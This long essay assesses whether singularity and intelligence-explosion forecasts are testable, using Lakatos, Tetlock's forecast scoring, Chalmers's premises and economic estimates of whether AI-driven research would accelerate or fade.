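Popper replied that a doctrine loses its scientific status if its promoters refuse to accept a refutation, and he thought this had happened to Marxism. His reply shifts attention from what forecasters say to what they do once the predicted date has passed. Most specialists still agree that his falsifiability criterion doesn't work, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*.

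### What supporters do after a failure

In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) objected that good scientists do not drop a theory whenever a fact contradicts it. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, it was common knowledge that the theory could not properly explain the moon's motion. Newtonians kept it and worked on the problem, and Lakatos thought they were right.

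Imre Lakatos proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single statements. A programme has a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of further assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. It is progressive if it leads people to novel facts, ones that nobody had imagined or that rival programmes contradict. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to calculate that a comet would return decades later, and it came back after both men were dead. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only invent theories to fit facts they already know. Marxists, for example, predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society, then explained the failure after it happened in Russia.

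In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of singularity forecasting is Good's intelligence explosion. The protective belt includes the date, the amount of computing power that matches a brain, and the kind of machine that will get there first. Good's date failed, and later forecasters kept the core and chose new dates. Lakatos permits this, but a new date by itself only fits the forecast to the known fact that the machine hasn't arrived. The revision counts as progress only if it brings a new prediction that turns out right.

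Vinge expected "symptoms" before the singularity itself. Machines would take over higher- and higher-level jobs until true technological unemployment arrived, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. Economists can check the claim about jobs, though he attached no numbers to it, but there is no unit for measuring how fast ideas spread. A bigger problem is that people who expect only ordinary technical progress also expect automation, so more automation does not favour one view over the other. Good's mechanism implies that AI systems should at some point speed up AI research, and that the speed-up should grow with each new generation of systems. Someone who expects ordinary progress has no particular reason to predict that growth.

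Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns has a thicker protective belt, because whenever a technology stalls, he can say that its successor is on the way. To make the law testable, he would have to state how long a gap between technologies would prove it wrong. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a long dispute on this point. The forecaster Theodore Modis objects that overall growth will itself level off, and Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long this will take. If both men stated how long they expect it to take, their forecasts could be checked against what happens.

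Lakatos wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes because these may need decades to produce results. He set no limit on how long, which is a weakness of his scheme. Good's article is now 61 years old, but a defender can fairly answer that nobody could test the mechanism until AI systems could do some AI research. That answer doesn't cover the dates, which forecasters offered as testable from the start. Lakatos also thought it honest to stick with a degenerating programme as long as its supporters keep the record public, which for singularity forecasters means printing the old dates beside the new ones.

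### Whether the word "pseudoscience" is useful

Laudan wanted to abandon the demarcation question, which he called uninteresting and intractable. He said that words like "pseudoscience" are only emotive, and preferred to ask how well tested each claim is and how well the evidence confirms it. The label's history partly supports his distrust. Lakatos pointed out that the Catholic Church banned Copernicus's theory as pseudoscientific in 1616, and that the Soviet Communist Party declared Mendelian genetics pseudoscientific in 1949. If Horgan had followed Laudan's advice, he would have dropped the label from his article and kept his argument about the neural code.

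Massimo Pigliucci rejected what he called Laudan's requiem, and Hansson gives a practical reason for keeping the word "pseudoscience". He compares two people who are wrong about fossils. A palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will discuss the matter with colleagues and probably change her mind. A creationist who believes that humans lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex* will avoid the crucial arguments. Pseudoscience has defences against evidence, so people have to deal with it differently from an ordinary mistake.

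Under the wider of two definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a claim is pseudoscientific if it is not scientific and it belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents try to give the impression that it is the most reliable knowledge on its subject. Hansson suggests reading "not scientific" as "at variance with the most reliable knowledge currently available". An error about the structure of DNA in an otherwise sound chemistry book meets only the first condition, so it is a mistake rather than pseudoscience.

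Good's 1965 article is not pseudoscience by this definition, because he put the word "Speculations" in the title. A fixed timetable for uploading comes much closer to pseudoscience. Neuroscientists have the most reliable knowledge about brains, and a writer who derives such a timetable from a "law" presents as established something that many of them doubt. Predictions of human-level AI by a given year are harder to classify, because there is so little reliable knowledge for them to contradict.

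Much singularity forecasting is therefore non-scientific, which Hansson distinguishes from pseudoscientific. Philosophy of religion and most business planning are also non-scientific. Maarten Boudry holds that the important boundary is between science and its counterfeits, and that the boundary between science and philosophy or everyday reasoning matters little. If Boudry is right, critics do not discredit Good by showing that he was doing philosophy.

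Hansson also reproduces a list of seven warning signs of pseudoscience. One of them, unrepeatable experiments, hardly applies to a field without experiments. Others do apply, including handpicked examples, neglect of refuting information, and tests that can only confirm. A book filled with exponential curves that happened to continue would rely on handpicked examples, and so does Pinker's list of futures imagined in his childhood that never arrived.

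### How forecasting researchers grade predictions

Psychologists who study forecasting have the narrower aim of finding out whether someone's predictions are any good. Starting in the 1980s, Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). To grade the predictions, he needed each question to have a deadline and an answer nobody could dispute afterwards, and he needed the experts to state their probabilities as numbers.

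Tetlock needed numbers because people can agree on a word while disagreeing about the odds. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and the journalist Dan Gardner retell a story about the CIA analyst Sherman Kent. In 1951 Kent's team agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent later asked them what odds they had in mind, and the answers ran from 20% to 80%. Readers could likewise attach very different odds to Vinge's word "surprised".

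A common way to grade a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose Vinge meant that he was 90% sure of an arrival between 2005 and 2030. His forecast would score 0.01 if it comes in that period and 0.81 if it doesn't. If he meant 70%, the scores would be 0.09 and 0.49.

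The rule also rewards honesty. A forecaster who privately believes that the probability is *q*, but publishes *p*, should expect a penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

This is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Anyone who exaggerates for publicity, or hedges to stay safe, expects a worse score for it.

Scoring works well for weather forecasts because they can be checked every day. After many forecasts, one can check whether the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A singularity would happen at most once, and a single outcome shows little about the accuracy of someone who gave it a 10% or a 60% chance. A singularity forecaster can build a record only by making many smaller predictions that fall due in the next few years. Lakatos's demand for novel facts also supports making such predictions.

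A forecast can be scored without a mechanism, and a forecaster with a long, good record might deserve trust without giving one. No one has such a record for singularities, so other people need to be able to examine the steps that would lead to one. Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 Vinge considered the singularity more certain than the processes that would bring it about, which he said were "not important". By 1993 he had proposed four routes. Several routes make the event more likely, but they also make the forecast harder to refute, because if one fails, three remain.

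Tetlock also recorded how experts explained their failed forecasts. A common defence was that they had been right about the event and wrong only about the timing. This is sometimes true, but it is a weak defence for a singularity forecaster, because Good had already described the event and its mechanism by 1965 and most of what others have added since is the date.

### Moving the definition

A forecaster can also keep the date but define the event more loosely. Vinge counted anyone with a close enough link to a computer as superhuman, and he wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Superhuman intelligence had therefore arrived by 1993 on the loosest reading, twelve years before his forecast window opened. The strictest reading requires an intelligence that surpasses the human mind as the human mind surpasses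 a dog's, which might still not exist in 2031 even if machines do most scientific research by then. Vinge's defenders and critics will be able to choose whichever reading suits them that year, as could the company heads who claimed in 2026 that the singularity had begun.

Fisher and Severini count the historian Henry Adams as a forerunner of the singularity forecasters. In the 1900s he derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, and he later extended the law to "Thought" itself. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. That date has passed and coal extraction is still finite, but nobody knows what it would mean for thought to go to infinity. An admirer could therefore cite the AI systems of 2025 as proof that Adams was right.

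Sceptics move definitions too. According to Eden, people in the 1970s thought that competent play at chess or the quiz game *Jeopardy!* was too difficult for machines. After computers had beaten the champions at both, critics called each success a minor application of existing technology and the systems narrow and brittle. Revising a definition is sometimes reasonable, as when chess turned out not to require general intelligence. But a sceptic who had said that only real intelligence could win at chess was wrong, and should admit it before proposing a new criterion.

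Some sceptics hold that intelligence is biological by definition, which makes "artificial intelligence" a contradiction in terms. No evidence about machines could refute this position. It also doesn't conflict with Good's prediction, which requires machines that design better machines, whatever they are called.

Eden wrote his 2016 report partly to defend the debate as legitimate. He concluded that the careful versions of the singularity are scientific hypotheses and that those in popular films are not. He complained that critics often attack the plot of *The Terminator*, in which a malevolent superintelligence sends robots to hunt people down, and think they have answered the research. Nearly all the careful versions reject that plot. They warn of a superintelligence that is indifferent to humans, as people are to an anthill in the path of a new motorway, and do not assume that it would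 spontaneously hate them.

Eden has shown that these predictions are more sensible than the films, but that is a lower standard than being scientific. A critic can answer that they still lack measurable terms, and Eden's own report supports that answer, because he lists as an open question whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. He discusses one proposed general measure of intelligence, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which adds up how well an agent performs in all possible environments and gives more weight to simpler ones. An environment's simplicity depends on the length of the shortest program that describes it, and no algorithm can find that length in every case. Eden concedes that nobody had yet tested whether the measure applies in practice.

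The critic is right about the word "intelligence", but a forecaster could avoid it by predicting that, by the end of 2030, an AI system will design and train a successor without human help, and that the successor will beat it on a set of tests published in 2026. Observers could check that prediction, but it is a much smaller claim than a singularity. To support the larger claim, the forecaster would have to explain how the smaller one leads to it.

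### Whether evidence can settle the dispute

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, doubt that the dispute is scientific. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and skeptics. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, and weak ones consider it probable. Weak skeptics make their own long-range predictions and reach a different conclusion, while strong skeptics think nobody can usefully make such predictions.

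In Fisher and Severini's view, everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognize it, how far ahead one can predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. They say the answers "are not liable to scientific proof". The strong transformationalist has to be certain of a favourable answer to all three, and they conclude that this takes something closer to faith in technology than to science.

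That conclusion is sound for the strong version. If each favourable answer has a probability of 80% and the three are independent, the chance that all three hold is only about 51%. But a 51% chance is still a respectable forecast, so the argument counts much less against the weak version. Lack of proof is not a special defect either, since, as Lakatos stressed, nobody can prove any scientific theory from facts. A forecast needs evidence that can raise or lower its probability. Fisher and Severini themselves cite such evidence for their third question, an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

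Long-range forecasting is a problem for sceptics as well as for those who predict a singularity. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years because he distrusted anything longer. Someone who shares his caution can't predict that there will be no singularity by 2045, because that is also a long-range forecast. Sceptics' fitted curves can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected the share of users to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%. To his credit, he had said that the figure was notional and that later data could change the curve.

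Fisher and Severini also raise the problem that a forecast about AI can affect whether it comes true. Astronomers don't have this problem, since Halley's comet returned whether or not anyone believed his prediction. If governments and companies believe that human-level AI is inevitable, they will race to build it first, which may help to bring it about. When a forecast by the head of an AI company comes true, part of the reason may be the money it attracted. A warning can have the opposite effect by persuading people to stop. A forecast about AI should therefore state its conditions, such as continued investment and no ban on the research.

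### Tests for the evidence

The following tests apply to predictions of a singularity and to confident denials of one. A forecast that fails one or two of them may still be worth considering, but others have less reason to act on it.

1. Believers and doubters could agree afterwards on whether the event had happened.
2. The forecaster gives a deadline, a probability in numbers, and the conditions under which the forecast holds.
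3. The forecast rests on a mechanism, and other people can check its steps one at a time.
4. It leads to predictions for the next few years that differ from what ordinary technical progress would lead people to expect.
5. The forecaster keeps all earlier predictions on public record, including the failures.
6. After a failure, the forecaster changes something other than the date or the meaning of the words.

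## The theory: would self-improvement speed up or fade

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. In 2010 Chalmers rewrote the argument as numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The premises are:

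1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Every premise is conditional on there being no war, deliberate ban or similar obstacle. The time limits are generous, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

### The assumption the argument needs

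Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and people should eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. These are good reasons to think human-level AI is possible, but they are little help in predicting when it will arrive. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the premise can be true even if no machine is ever conscious.

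The second premise depends on whether people build the first human-level AI with a method they can easily extend. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to have children who are reliably cleverer than their parents. Copying a brain has a similar drawback, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising, because engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. The leading AI systems of the 2020s all came from machine learning, so this premise is easier to believe now than in 2010.

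The third premise, Good's own claim, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and after 49 such generations intelligence has risen more than a hundredfold. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever and the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

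Chalmers regards diminishing returns of this kind as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He still finds the thesis plausible, partly because small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing important. The thesis requires better designers to produce proportionately better designers, and this example is weak support for that because the first computers were far less intelligent than Turing.

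The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take about a century at two years each, or about twelve years at three months each. A steady 10% gain per generation produces only exponential growth unless the generations also get shorter.

### Whether machines can improve machine design

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objected to Chalmers's second premise. He expected machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and his six arguments are only against a runaway, by which he means exponential growth in intelligence.

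He considers the "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest. It holds that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it. Deep learning had made machines much better at recognizing speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself. People had to improve it, and they did so slowly. He sees the same limitation in humans, who find it much easier to get better at one task than to get better at learning in general.

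That was a fair description of AI in 2016. But designing a learning algorithm is also a task, and nothing prevents engineers from training a machine to do it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. Writing code is only part of research, so this doesn't show that AI can improve itself without human help, but Walsh's clean separation between doing tasks and improving AI no longer holds.

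Walsh's "anthropocentric" argument is that human intelligence is one point on a long scale, and there is no special reason for it to be the tipping point. Believers in a singularity may answer that only humans can design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes people are clever enough to start the process, which is what believers have to prove. He is right about that, but the argument for a singularity doesn't depend on a threshold at the human level. It requires machines that can do the work of AI researchers, and they could begin with a small share of that work while still being worse than people at many other things.

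The "fast thinking dog" argument, based on Vinge's example, is that faster chips alone will not produce intelligence. This is a good reply to forecasts of AI based on chip speeds, but it is weaker once a machine can already do research, because then speed matters a great deal. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining that today's human AI researchers were ten times slower, in which case progress would probably slow dramatically.

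### A one-line model

The simplest mathematical version of the loop is

dI/dt = k × I^p

Here I is the level of machine intelligence, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, k sets the initial pace, and ^ means "to the power of". The exponent p describes the feedback. Doubling intelligence doubles the speed of progress if p is 1, more than doubles it if p is larger, and less than doubles it if p is smaller.

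With I starting at 1 and k at 0.1 a year, intelligence initially grows at 10% a year, whatever the value of p.

| p | Formula for I after t years | Year 10 | Year 19 | Year 20 | Year in which I reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 | 180 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 46 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − 0.05t)² | 4 | 400 | infinite | 18 |

With p = 0.5, machines keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. With p = 1, the growth is exponential. With p = 1.5, it is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity at year 20, when its denominator falls to zero.

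After ten years, halfway to the supposed explosion, the first two cases differ by only a fifth, so they would be hard to tell apart with imprecise measurements. Even perfect measurements would not settle what comes later, because p could change. Ord (2026) argues more generally in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that nobody can tell from a finite stretch of progress whether a process will explode.

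The value of p also depends on the unit of measurement. Walsh and Chalmers warn that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, as Ord explains, so each fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor. Chess programs' ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate, which some papers describe as linear progress, but measured by those odds the programs have improved exponentially. A claim that intelligence will or won't grow exponentially therefore means little unless its author names the unit.

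### What infinity in a formula means

The formula in the table gives an infinite value at year 20, which means it must stop describing the world at some earlier time. Year 20 is therefore not the date of an infinitely intelligent machine. Ord reports that even Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, and that he preferred a formula that grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

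The formula may still be useful up to that time. Suppose a limit stops all progress at 100 times the starting level. The hyperbolic case reaches it in 18 years, the exponential case in 46, and the slowest case in 180, so the exponent greatly changes the timing even though nothing becomes infinite.

A few quantities can also become infinite without anything strange happening. A machine that stops making mistakes at a certain kind of work has an accuracy of 100% and an infinite average time between mistakes. Ord notes that the time horizon, a common measure of AI progress, somewhat resembles the time between mistakes. An infinite time horizon would mean that the machine was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly.

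The one-line model also treats improvement as continuous, but engineers improve AI in steps. Each step includes having an idea, testing it, and usually training a new system. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined programs that design faster computers. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the programs would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. By year 4 they would have completed infinitely many doublings.

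But if no step can take less than three months, the computers are 32 times as fast at year 4 as at the start, and their speed then rises sixteenfold every year. Ord proves that a model made of such steps can reach infinity only if the steps shorten towards zero quickly enough, however much each step achieves. He thinks a minimum step length is likely. In that case progress would speed up while machines replaced human researchers, then settle into very fast exponential growth, and finally level off. A minimum step length rules out a mathematical singularity, but a technological one would still be possible because sixteenfold growth a year would be too fast for people to follow.

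Two more of Walsh's arguments concern where progress would level off. One, the "limits of intelligence" argument, is that physics constrains any thinking machine and that complex systems may have their own limits, just as people seem able to maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh concedes that human intelligence need not be near such a limit, but he sees little reason to assume the limit is far above us. Chalmers answers that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. I see no way to quantify either intuition. Ord adds that progress could stop much lower, at the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow.

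The "computational complexity" argument concerns problems that no increase in speed would solve. Some are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve them in every case. For others, the work grows faster than exponentially with the size of the problem. But people can't solve these problems either, and a superintelligence only has to be far better than people. The argument would matter more if designing better AI were itself such a problem, in which case researchers would see diminishing returns.

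### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists have long studied a similar loop, because technology helps people to invent more technology. Recent papers on AI mostly use a formula that goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of A = a × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research helps. Economists usually assume it is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

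If research effort stays constant, the growth rate falls as A rises. Jones thought that technology had kept growing exponentially because the population had. Automated researchers could supply the growing research effort instead. If better software lets the same chips run proportionately more of them, R rises in step with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth then accelerates only if λ is greater than β, which means λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is roughly the number of times technology doubles when total research effort doubles once. The result is the one-line model again, with p = 1 + λ − β.

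The best-known evidence that β is above zero is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 article by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that sustaining the same rate of progress in computer chips, farming and medicine took more and more research. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about eighteen times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

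This result, which sceptics often cite, doesn't show that a feedback loop would fade. Over those four decades the number of transistors doubled about twenty times, while research effort doubled about four times. That puts λ/β for chips at about 5, well above the threshold, but this figure is too high for AI software. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured effort in money, which covers equipment as well as people. In a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips, only the labour grows, so the ratio is lower.

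Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related objection in 2011, which Walsh quotes. They argued that scientists need more specialized knowledge the deeper they go into a natural system, and that this "complexity brake" slows progress towards understanding the mind. Kurzweil answered that the genome holds far too little information to specify every circuit in the brain separately. He concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of designs, and that scientists need to understand only those.

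Kurzweil's answer shows that the brain's design is compact, but a compact design can still be very hard to work out. The exchange also matters less now that engineers have built capable AI without decoding the brain. Allen's remaining objection is that β is large. Nearly everyone accepts that something slows self-improvement. The dispute is over whether this slowing outweighs the extra research that AI makes possible, and Allen and Greaves gave no figure for that.

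Walsh's own "diminishing returns" argument has the same gap. He observes that AI projects often make easy gains at first and then get stuck. He calculates that if each generation gains only half as much as the one before, a system may never do better than double its intelligence. The arithmetic is correct, but he chose the half as an illustration, and it would take data to show whether gains really shrink like that.

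### Estimates for AI software

Several researchers have tried to estimate the ratio for AI software from past progress. Tom Davidson of Forethought did so with Daniel Eth and, separately, with Thomas Houlden. Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI studied chess programs, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also for Epoch AI, studied language models and computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares their results and adds a new estimate.

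| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
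| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. On this evidence, acceleration is somewhat more likely than not once AI does all the research, provided nothing outside the formula slows progress.

Chan and colleagues, who include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimated how fast self-improvement might be. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

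There are reasons to distrust the 17-month estimate. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas economists normally expect less than a doubling. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress credited to research may have come from the rapid growth in computing power over the same years. Limiting λ to 1 while keeping its ratio to β the same lengthens the estimate to about 23 months. The original calculation also ends with efficiency doubling every 12 days, while a large training run can take three months or more. To keep that pace, each new model would have to bring several doublings at once, or engineers would have to find most of the gains without retraining.

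Other errors could mean that the true ratio is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements that engineers make after a model's main training, such as giving it better tools. They also treat one brilliant researcher as equivalent to some number of mediocre ones.

Tadepalli finds that last assumption implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI therefore has to take over a growing share of research tasks and also do each task with less and less computing power. Neither is enough on its own. By his formula, if machines did 90% of the tasks at unlimited speed, the remaining 10% would limit the total speed-up of research to tenfold if no task could substitute for another, or to about 370-fold at the degree of substitution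 he prefers.

His central estimates satisfy both conditions, the first easily and the second barely. When he varied the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

The biggest source of uncertainty is how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. One estimate, based on the falling price of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions, would by itself put the ratio at about 1.4. Another comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and found that most of the gains depended on large scale. Innovations that help only in ever larger training runs do little for a loop with a fixed number of chips. Counting only the gains that don't depend on scale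 would put the ratio at about 0.1, and the loop would fade quickly.

### More researchers, the same chips

Deutsch and Pinker objected to the idea of runaway improvement because experiments take time however fast a machine thinks. In AI research, experiments also take computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's. These AI researchers would all have to test their ideas on a limited stock of chips.

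Whether this would stop them depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. If researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing better experiments and learning more from small ones, extra labour will keep speeding up research. But if labour and chips are needed together, as drivers and lorries are, extra labour is useless without more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) concluded in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that an explosion in software alone requires labour and computing power to be good substitutes. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, depending on how they model research.

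The disagreement is largely about how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers must test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, experiments grow more expensive as those models grow, and the available data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms don't remove this obstacle, because they make the experiments and the largest models cheaper in the same proportion. But researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that settling the question requires more data.

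This gap also affects the estimates of λ/β. Tadepalli's model and Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation both leave out computing power for experiments, so their results describe what would happen if experiments were not a bottleneck. Over several years, AI companies could use the money AI earns to buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) includes this second loop in its models, but the loop is much slower than one in software.

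### More than one kind of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to the idea that intelligence is a single quantity a machine could increase. In a 2017 essay he argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, so improving a brain on its own achieves little. In 2019 he proposed a definition that Ord summarizes as capability per unit of input. By this definition, a system that has mastered many tasks is not very intelligent if it needed enormous amounts of data and computing power to learn them.

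Chalmers had already restated his argument to meet this kind of objection. He replaces intelligence with some ability, possibly programming, that increases the power to create systems with more of the same ability. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, and it can build a better one still, then programming ability explodes whether or not anyone calls it intelligence. Other abilities rise only as far as they depend on programming.

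This restatement saves the argument but weakens its conclusion. An explosion in programming ability could leave a machine no better at running a company or judging a political crisis, and Chalmers accepts that it is an open question how strongly abilities are correlated. The economists' models are narrower still, because many of them define A as efficiency and so describe a growing number of automated researchers rather than increasingly intelligent ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as a lower limit on what could happen, since the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent, but he notes that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

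In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He calls the growth this requires scientifically implausible, and argues that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom has overcome the case for scepticism. This is a fair criticism of Chalmers's 2010 argument, which supported the proportionality thesis with little more than intuition and the example of Turing.

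Estimates made since then are consistent with acceleration, so "implausible" is too strong a word for its early stages. But the claim Thorstad disputes requires λ/β to stay above 1 while intelligence rises by orders of magnitude. The estimates also come from years when people did nearly all the research and the supply of chips kept growing. Chan and colleagues agree that the ratio must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then.

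## Historical curves: what acceleration in the past can support

Kurzweil's forecast depends more on history than on any theory of how machines would improve themselves. He bases the law of accelerating returns mainly on the price of computing since 1890 and on the dates of major events since the formation of our galaxy. The computing data are much stronger evidence than the dates.

### The price of computing

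In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) worked out how many calculations per second 49 well-known calculators and computers each delivered for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, the points curved upwards. By his estimate, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

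The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Moore doubted that a singularity would come. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide. He treated it as one S-curve in a series, in which each technology levels off and another takes over, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

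Kurzweil also put his law into equations. In them, better computers help engineers design still better ones, which produces exponential growth, and rising investment keeps shortening the doubling time. But the equations assume that each calculation adds as much to engineers' knowledge as the one before, so they don't allow for ideas getting harder to find. They also assume that spending on computing rises exponentially, but it can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

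In a 2007 history of computing, the economist William Nordhaus found that performance had improved more than a trillionfold since people calculated by hand. Kurzweil was therefore right about the scale of the change and right that it continued across several technologies. But Nordhaus also found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War, which fits poorly with the idea of a law that has operated smoothly since 1890.

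The doubling time did not keep shrinking. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, released between 2006 and 2021. Their performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Few industries have ever improved that fast, but this pace is much slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported for 2001.

Kurzweil's dates depend heavily on how often the computing power that a dollar buys doubles. He estimated that a brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, and asked when $1,000 would buy that much. His formula gives about 2.5 billion for the year 2000, which leaves 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, they take until 2023, the date he gave, but at one every two and a half years, they take until about 2057. The date is much less sensitive to the brain estimate, since, as he correctly pointed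 out, even a large error there would move it by relatively few years.

### When an S-curve looks exponential

Growth towards a ceiling can look exponential for a long time. On a logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is the starting rate multiplied by the share of the ceiling still to go. If growth starts at 40% a year, continuously compounded, it slows like this:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Yearly growth rate | Fall from the starting rate |
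|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 40% | none |
| 10% | 36% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 4% | 90% |

A fall in the growth rate from 40% to 36% is easy to miss in rough data, but by then the curve is only five and a half years from reaching half its ceiling. Someone who extended the 36% rate for eleven years would predict a value more than five times the ceiling, when the true value would be 90% of it.

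If early data can't reveal the ceiling, critics of singularity predictions can't use those data to show that the ceiling is near. Almost everything that grows follows an S-curve, so saying that a trend will follow one is a forecast only if the critic also says where the curve will flatten.

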